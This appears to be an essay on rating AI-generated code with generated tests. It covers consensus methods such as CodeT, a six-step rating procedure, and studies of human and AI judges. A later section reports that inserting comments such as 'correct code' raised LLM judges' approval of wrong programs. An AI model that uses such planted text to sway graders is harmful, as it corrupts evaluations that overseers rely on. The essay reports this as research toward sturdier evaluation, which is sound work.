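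If no single program or test is trustworthy, a developer can generate many of each and see which ones agree. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced this method in *CodeT*. The same model writes a batch of programs and a batch of tests, and CodeT runs every program on every test. It then groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. Each group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass, and CodeT picks a program from the highest-scoring group. With one of OpenAI's Codex models, this raised the share of HumanEval problems solved by a single chosen program from 47.0% to 65.8%.

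Suppose a model writes ten leap-year functions. Six check only for divisibility by 4, and the other four are correct. The model also writes five tests, in which the expected results are True for 2000 and 2024 and False for 1900, 2023 and 2100. The faulty functions each pass three tests, so as a group they score 6 × 3 = 18. The correct ones pass all five and score 4 × 5 = 20, so CodeT picks a correct function even though most of the functions are wrong.

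If the model makes the same mistake in its tests and expects True for 1900 and 2100, the faulty functions score 6 × 5 = 30 and the correct ones 4 × 3 = 12, so the faulty functions rank higher.

Chen and colleagues assumed that incorrect programs are diverse and seldom agree by chance. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives evidence on how well this assumption holds for HumanEval's short exercises. Four models each wrote a program for all 164 problems. On 147 of them, the four programs gave identical results on every test input, and 95.2% of the shared answers were correct. On the other 17, the most common answer was correct only 52.9% of the time.

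These figures imply that the most common answer was wrong on 15 problems, and that all four models agreed on the wrong answer in 7 of those. Unanimous agreement therefore only about doubled the odds that an answer was correct, which is weaker evidence than a pass from the stronger suite in the earlier Bayes' rule example. Most unanimous answers were correct mainly because the exercises were easy for these models.

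Some later methods use no expected results. In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026) had Gemini models write 50 programs and a varied set of inputs for each problem. They ran the programs on the inputs, grouped the programs that behaved identically and picked one from the largest group. This is differential testing with many programs, and the largest group serves as the oracle.

The choice of inputs mattered much more than the voting rule. In one comparison, the chosen program was correct on 97.2% of problems when the model first listed kinds of input, such as an empty list or a list with duplicates, and then wrote examples of each. The figure was 89.4% with random inputs and 86.6% with the examples in the problem description. AI models are evidently good at choosing inputs, even when the outputs they predict for those inputs are unreliable.

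On average, the vote failed to choose an available correct program on only 1.5% to 2.7% of problems, but these errors tended to recur on the same problems. Across 18 combinations of model, settings and problem set, Jiang and colleagues counted 119 such errors on 52 problems, 34 of which had errors in more than one combination. In 88 of the 119 cases, a single program written without random sampling was correct, so the vote replaced a right answer with a more popular wrong one.

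The most common program among those generated can be wrong, a problem that earlier work cited in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) named the "popularity trap". *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) gives an example from a programming contest in which the most common program was wrong and checking against generated tests did not identify a correct one either.

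The method in *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) discards generated tests that conflict with the consensus of generated programs. This removes many careless errors, but if most of the programs share a misunderstanding, the method discards the correct test. Using a different model may not solve the problem, because models often learn from similar data. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that AI-written suites concentrate on mistakes typical of AI models and miss more of the bugs in human-written code.

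### Whether generated tests help people

The experiments above ran tests automatically. They don't show whether a person who reads a generated test judges code any better.

It might help because deciding whether 1900 was a leap year is easier than deciding whether a whole function is correct. In the Mechanical Turk experiment described earlier, qualified workers could often make such decisions, though less reliably when the documentation was unclear.

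People also have to be willing to read the tests. According to *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), users of older generators such as EvoSuite don't always like the expected results the tools produce, and some prefer to write their own.

Evidence from real projects is indirect. Banik and colleagues found that maintainers accepted 59.7% of agents' submissions with several kinds of strong check, compared with 72.6% of those with only weak checks. The submissions with strong checks were larger and received 2.4 times as much review. After the researchers adjusted for size, agent, type of task and other differences, the odds of acceptance were 28% higher for submissions with several kinds of strong check. The tests may have reassured reviewers, or the agents may have written better code when they wrote better tests.

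A reader who has never seen a test fail can't tell whether it can fail. The ploeh blog post *On epistemological soundness of using LLMs to generate automated tests* recommends deliberately breaking the code, checking that the test fails and then undoing the change. This is mutation testing by hand, so it catches tests that don't really check anything, but not tests that expect the wrong result.

### When a generated test should change a rating

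A rater needs to know where a generated test's expected result came from. If it came from the candidate's own code, a pass shows only that the code still does what it did when the test was generated. If it came from the request, a pass is evidence that the code is correct, and the strength of that evidence depends on which errors the test would have caught.

Tests from a model that could not have solved the task deserve less trust. *Scoring Verifiers* (2025) found that models that did better on standard programming exercises generally wrote better tests. If the same model wrote the code and the tests, a pass is even weaker evidence, because one misreading of the request can affect both.

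When code fails a generated test, the code may have a bug, but the test may also be wrong. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026) had three models write tests for six Java projects. Nearly 20% of the tests did not compile, and almost 43% did not pass. Bugs in the projects are unlikely to explain most of those failures. Once a rater has confirmed that a test's expected result matches the request, it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote the test.

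A description of the fault makes this check easier. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) concludes that AI-written tests are most valuable when developers are fixing a known bug, because the model then has information about what went wrong. The projects that strengthened HumanEval and SWE-bench had a similar advantage, since they could compare results with an accepted solution.

A rater comparing two candidate programs can benefit from generated inputs without trusting generated answers. In differential testing, the rater can run both programs on thousands of inputs and look up the right answer only where their outputs differ.

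## A procedure for rating code with test results

A test result is useful to a rater who knows what the tests required and whether they ran properly. A person or an AI judge can make the necessary checks by following these six steps in order.

1. Before looking at any results, write down what the request requires. Add two or three inputs that could easily go wrong, with the right result for each, and note anything the request leaves open.
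2. Open the test suite to see which inputs it tries and what each check would accept.
3. Assign each failure to the code, the test or the machine, using the error message and the request.
4. Think of a plausible wrong version of the program and find an input on which it would differ from a correct one. Run the candidate on that input. In a comparison, also look for an input on which the two candidates differ.
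5. Rerun the code if its result could depend on timing, the date, chance or a network.
6. Record correctness, confidence and code quality separately. Allow "cannot tell" as a verdict on correctness, with a reason.

The requirements come first because a rater who has already seen "12 of 12 passed" may assume the task is only what the tests check. OpenAI used a similar order in its SWE-Bench Pro audit, where engineers judged each task before seeing the automated analysis.

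The two ratings below are for correctness. A 5 means the code is completely correct, a 3 means its main functionality works but some required behaviour is wrong, and a 1 means it doesn't do the task.

### Rating a clean pass

The requested function checks whether a year is a leap year in the Gregorian calendar. The candidate returns `year % 4 == 0` and passes its two tests, on 2023 and 2024. As in the earlier example, the rater starts out 60% confident that the code is correct. The likely mistakes are checking only for divisibility by 4 and treating every century year as an ordinary year.

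| Stage | What the rater finds | Correctness score | Chance that the code is completely correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write requirements | 1900 should give False and 2000 should give True | None yet | 60% |
| See the result | 2 of 2 passed, with 100% coverage | 5 | 83% |
| Open the suite | Neither test tries a century year | Cannot tell | 60% |
| Assign failures | There are none | Cannot tell | 60% |
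| Try a separating input | 1900 gives True | 3 | 0% |
| Consider rerunning | Nothing in the code can vary | 3 | 0% |

A pass from the stronger suite in the Bayes' rule example would justify the 83%, and a rater who hasn't read this suite might assume that it is about as good. A rater who reads it will see that the pass doesn't justify any increase, because both of the likely wrong versions would pass too.

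The final record might give the code 3 for correctness, with high confidence, and 4 out of 5 for quality because it is short and readable. It should also include the failing input, so anyone who doubts the score can check it in seconds. The function is so short that a rater who had written down the century rule could also have noticed it was missing by reading the code.

### Rating a failure caused by a name

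In the second case, the request is the same and doesn't specify a name for the function. The candidate is correct:

```python
def leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

The suite tests 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000 by calling `is_leap`. All four tests fail with the message "name 'is_leap' is not defined".

| Stage | What the rater finds | Correctness score | Chance that the code is completely correct |
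|---|---|---|---|
| Write requirements | The same rule as before, and no required name | None yet | 60% |
| See the result | 0 of 4 passed | 1 | 10% |
| Open the suite | The expected values are right, but every test calls `is_leap` | 1 | 10% |
| Assign failures | No test reached the function, so the fault is in the tests | Cannot tell | 60% |
| Try separating inputs | With the name fixed, 1900 and 2000 both give the right result | 5 | Almost 100% |
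| Consider rerunning | Nothing in the code can vary | 5 | Almost 100% |

To fix the name, the rater adds the line `is_leap = leap_year` to a copy of the test file. This lets the tests call the function without changing its code. The rater should record this change but should not repair the candidate's logic, because that would mean rating different code.

The failure would count against the code if the request had specified the function's name or included a project that already called `is_leap`. A 3 would then be fairer than a 5, even though the leap-year rule is right.

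A rater who compared these two candidates by counting passes would prefer the incorrect one, which passed both of its tests, to the correct one, which passed none.

### Evidence on reading tests first

Nobody has tested the six steps together. Researchers have run experiments on reading tests before code, using separating inputs, and letting AI judges run code. The other steps are writing down the requirements first, assigning a cause to each failure, rerunning, and keeping the scores separate. They are inferences from the problems described in earlier sections.

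*Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of review order in which 92 developers reviewed changes to a Java project. The researchers had planted bugs and maintainability problems, such as misleading names, in the program and its tests. Some reviewers saw the tests first and others saw the program first, but all of them could switch between the two.

| Share of planted problems found | Tests first | Program first |
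|---|---|---|
| Bugs in the tests | 40% | 17% |
| Bugs in the program | 28% | 33% |
| Maintainability problems in the program | 8% | 21% |

The differences in the first and last rows were statistically significant, but the difference in program bugs was not. Reading the tests first therefore helps a rater judge the tests, but there is no sign that it helps find faults in the code. It may also draw attention away from code quality, so there is reason to reread the code before scoring quality. The reviewers were looking for bugs, not rating code from its test results, so the effect on ratings could differ.

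A second experiment suggests that a short list of easily forgotten faults may be useful. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, gave 85 developers code with three planted bugs, two of them of the same type. Some reviewers saw a comment from an earlier reviewer pointing out one of those two. In one version, the comment was about a missing check for null (an absent value) in a function's input, which reviewers rarely look for. Of the 21 reviewers who saw this comment, 13 found the other missing check, compared with 2 of the 17 who didn't see it.

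A comment about an unhandled corner case, which reviewers already tend to look for, made no significant difference to how many found the second such bug. With the comment, 10 of 22 reviewers found it, and without the comment, 8 of 25 did. Neither comment significantly reduced the number of reviewers who found the third bug, but the groups were too small to rule out some distraction. In the null-check version, 14 of 21 found the third bug with the comment and 14 of 17 without it.

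Some reviewers who missed a corner case said they had assumed the tests covered every corner case. A rater can check that assumption by reading the tests.

Automatic testing may encourage the same assumption. Sun and colleagues (2026) repeated *When testing meets code review* (Spadini, Aniche and colleagues, 2018), a study of how reviewers discuss test code. They found that reviewers discussed defects and test improvements less after projects adopted GitHub Actions, a service that can run tests automatically. Their study was not a controlled experiment, so something else may have caused the decline.

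### Evidence on separating inputs

The evidence is stronger for asking people about a specific input than about the whole program. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) gave 15 programmers three tasks, each with four faulty AI-written programs and one correct reference solution. For one task, the programmers chose from the five programs. For another, they first approved or rejected two generated tests that distinguished between the programs, and a tool removed any program inconsistent with their answers. For the remaining task, they supplied the tests' expected results themselves.

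Average accuracy was 0.40 when people only read and ran the programs, 0.84 when they judged tests first and 0.64 when they supplied results. Only the increase to 0.84 was statistically significant. Part of the gain came from having fewer wrong programs left to consider, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of thinking about a separating input.

The study also shows that people can make mistakes when they write down expected results. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting up from 0. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test expecting 0 approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. The tool then removed the correct program because its output didn't match their answer. A rater whose expected result differs from the program's should reread the request before marking the code wrong. Fakhoury and colleagues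 call an option to skip a test "imperative" for this reason, though they didn't measure how much it would help.

The system in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) allowed for such mistakes by lowering the probability of programs that disagreed with a person's answer instead of removing them. Eleven people who couldn't program used it to choose database queries for 240 questions. They saw a small table of data and several possible answers, including "none of the above".

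One task was to list the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty query listed the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then kept the names on both lists. In a table where Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat, this query returns "Alice", although neither student has both pets. Anyone can see that this answer is wrong, even though an expert might miss the fault in the query.

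The non-programmers' combined answers identified a correct query for 75% of the questions, the same accuracy as the database experts who originally labelled the questions. The AI model's first choice was correct for 59%. Two of the researchers set the answer key using the same system, which may have favoured it slightly.

The system looked for inputs of at most 30 rows of data on which the most likely queries would return different results. A rater should also keep inputs small, because an input that distinguishes between programs is useless if the rater can't work out the right result.

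With several candidates, the best input divides them as evenly as possible. Fakhoury and colleagues score a test by counting the candidates that pass and those that fail, then dividing the smaller count by the larger. If six of ten leap-year functions check only for divisibility by 4 and the other four are correct, a test on 1900 scores 4/6, or about 0.67. A test on 2024 scores zero because all ten functions give the same answer.

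AI judges have gained less from this method. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *S*, had an AI judge choose between programs for coding problems after seeing their results on inputs written to distinguish them. On average across four models, the judge chose a correct program on 57.5% of problems, compared with 55.6% when it only read the programs. The researchers ran each experiment once, so chance could explain some of this difference.

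### Giving AI judges tools

An AI judge that can run code can carry out several of the steps itself. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a judge that first decides whether a tool would help. For code, it can use a service that writes tests, runs them and reports a conclusion on each answer. The judge then uses these conclusions to choose the better answer. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary AI judge chooses instead.

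For each of 310 difficult programming problems, the judge compared a correct solution with a GPT-4 solution that had failed the tests. With one widely used set of judging instructions, accuracy rose from 38% to 72% when the judge could run code.

The 38% is worse than random guessing, probably because the ordinary judges preferred the style of the AI-written programs, all of which were wrong. Much of the improvement may have come from overcoming this preference, so the improvement would probably be smaller if the same model wrote both programs. Even with the tools, the judge chose the wrong program more than a quarter of the time.

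The tools reduced accuracy by up to 9% on simple coding problems, where ordinary judges were already more than 97% accurate. Findeis and colleagues suggest that running the code introduced new errors. An unreliable tool can correct many mistakes on hard problems, but on easy ones there are few to correct, and the tool may add new ones.

### Where to spend the effort

Raters may not have time for every step, though some steps may add little. Reviews in the 2019 experiment took about seven minutes with the tests first and six and a half with the program first. The programmers who judged generated tests finished slightly sooner than those who didn't. Neither difference was statistically significant. But checking a large suite or repairing a broken environment can take much longer than the rating itself.

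Raters can save the most time by sharing work between ratings. They can reuse the requirements, the check of the test suite and the inputs that best separate the answers for every answer to the same request. If this work takes 15 minutes and a platform collects 30 answers to the request, it averages 30 seconds per answer.

When both programs in a single comparison pass the existing tests, the rater should first look for an input on which they behave differently, because those tests can't distinguish between them. A fuzzing tool can do this search. Ouyang and Chen (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, use one to find inputs that exercise different parts of the candidates' code, then group candidates that behave alike. Their method needs no existing tests and no further calls to an AI model.

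The remaining effort should go to passes that are most likely to be false or would do the most harm. These include:

- tasks that are hard for the model, especially if the program passed only after many attempts
- code from a model trained on similar tests
- features that delete data, handle money or control access
- ratings that developers will use for training, since a model can learn from the mistake

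A rater can stop testing once no plausible further finding would change the score. For example, a to-do app that loses every task when the page reloads is incorrect regardless of the results of other tests.

The rater should still apply the full procedure to a random sample of quick ratings to learn how many false passes the quick method lets through. If a full check of 50 randomly chosen clean passes finds 5 wrong programs, the estimated rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 22%. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to distinguish a rate of one in ten from one in two.

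"Cannot tell" also saves effort, because a rater doesn't have to force a decision that the request doesn't support. But raters could use it to avoid difficult work, which would leave mostly easy tasks in the data. Requiring a reason, such as "the request allows both results" or "the program never started", makes this easier to detect.

### When a run should outweigh a reading

The other objection is that raters who distrust passing tests may rely more on how convincing the code looks. This is a danger with AI judges. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), Moon, Hwang and colleagues added the comment "correct code" to the top of Python programs. GPT-4o then approved 49% of the wrong programs, up from 37%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet approved 35%, up from 19%. Comments that misdescribed the task instead made GPT-4o reject 40% of correct programs, up from 15%.

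Asking a judge to write test cases before scoring only partly reduced the effect of misleading comments. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the "correct code" comment raised approvals of wrong programs by 12 percentage points without this instruction and by 7 with it. The instruction also lowered the judge's accuracy on programs without misleading comments from 71.6% to 66.75%.

These models are old, but *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports similar problems with other judges. The judges' accuracy rose when cues in the prompt, such as an appeal to authority, favored the right answer, and fell sharply when they favored the wrong one. One precaution is to remove comments before an AI judge scores correctness and restore them before it scores quality.

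Even a pass that the rater distrusts is better evidence of correctness than a failure. With the weaker suite from the Bayes' rule example, a program that passes has a 70% chance of being correct and one that fails has a 16% chance. The rater should rate the passing program higher, even if the failing one has good comments, unless they find a specific fault in the passing program or find that an unfair test caused the other's failure.

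If a rater's reading of the code and a run disagree about what the code does, the rater should trust the run. *CodeCrash* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o worked through a function step by step and reached the right output, then rejected it because a false comment said that the code had no effect. Running the function would have confirmed the output. If a rater reads a leap-year function and expects it to return False for 1900, but it returns True when run, the rater has misread the code.

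The run should also record the application's final state. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two ways of grading AI agents on 120 computer tasks. Programmed checks that inspected the application's final state agreed with human verdicts on 113 tasks, while an AI judge that examined screenshots and the agent's actions agreed on 95. For a to-do app, a rater can learn more by checking whether a task is in storage after a reload than by looking at a screenshot of the list.

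The request, not the test run, determines what the code should do. A failed check therefore overrides a favourable judgement from reading the code only if the request supports the check and the machine didn't cause the failure. When both conditions hold, a well-written explanation of why the code works should not raise its correctness rating.

A rater can override a clean pass after reading the code if they can name an input that would give a wrong result, or a requirement that the code plainly violates. The rater should run that input where possible. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports a few programs that passed their tests although an AI judge had correctly called them wrong. But judges also approved wrong programs, most often because they missed faulty behaviour (37% of those cases). Some requirements, such as limits on memory use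 or protection against attackers, may need a special test or a careful reading because ordinary tests don't check them.

Code doesn't warrant a lower correctness score just because it looks fragile or differs from the reference solution. *LMR-BENCH* (2025) found that an AI judge sometimes rejected working code because it differed from the reference. When people and the judge disagreed, the people had nearly always accepted the code. If the rater suspects a fault but can't identify one, the confidence score should reflect that suspicion. The quality score should reflect whether the code is awkward or needlessly complicated.
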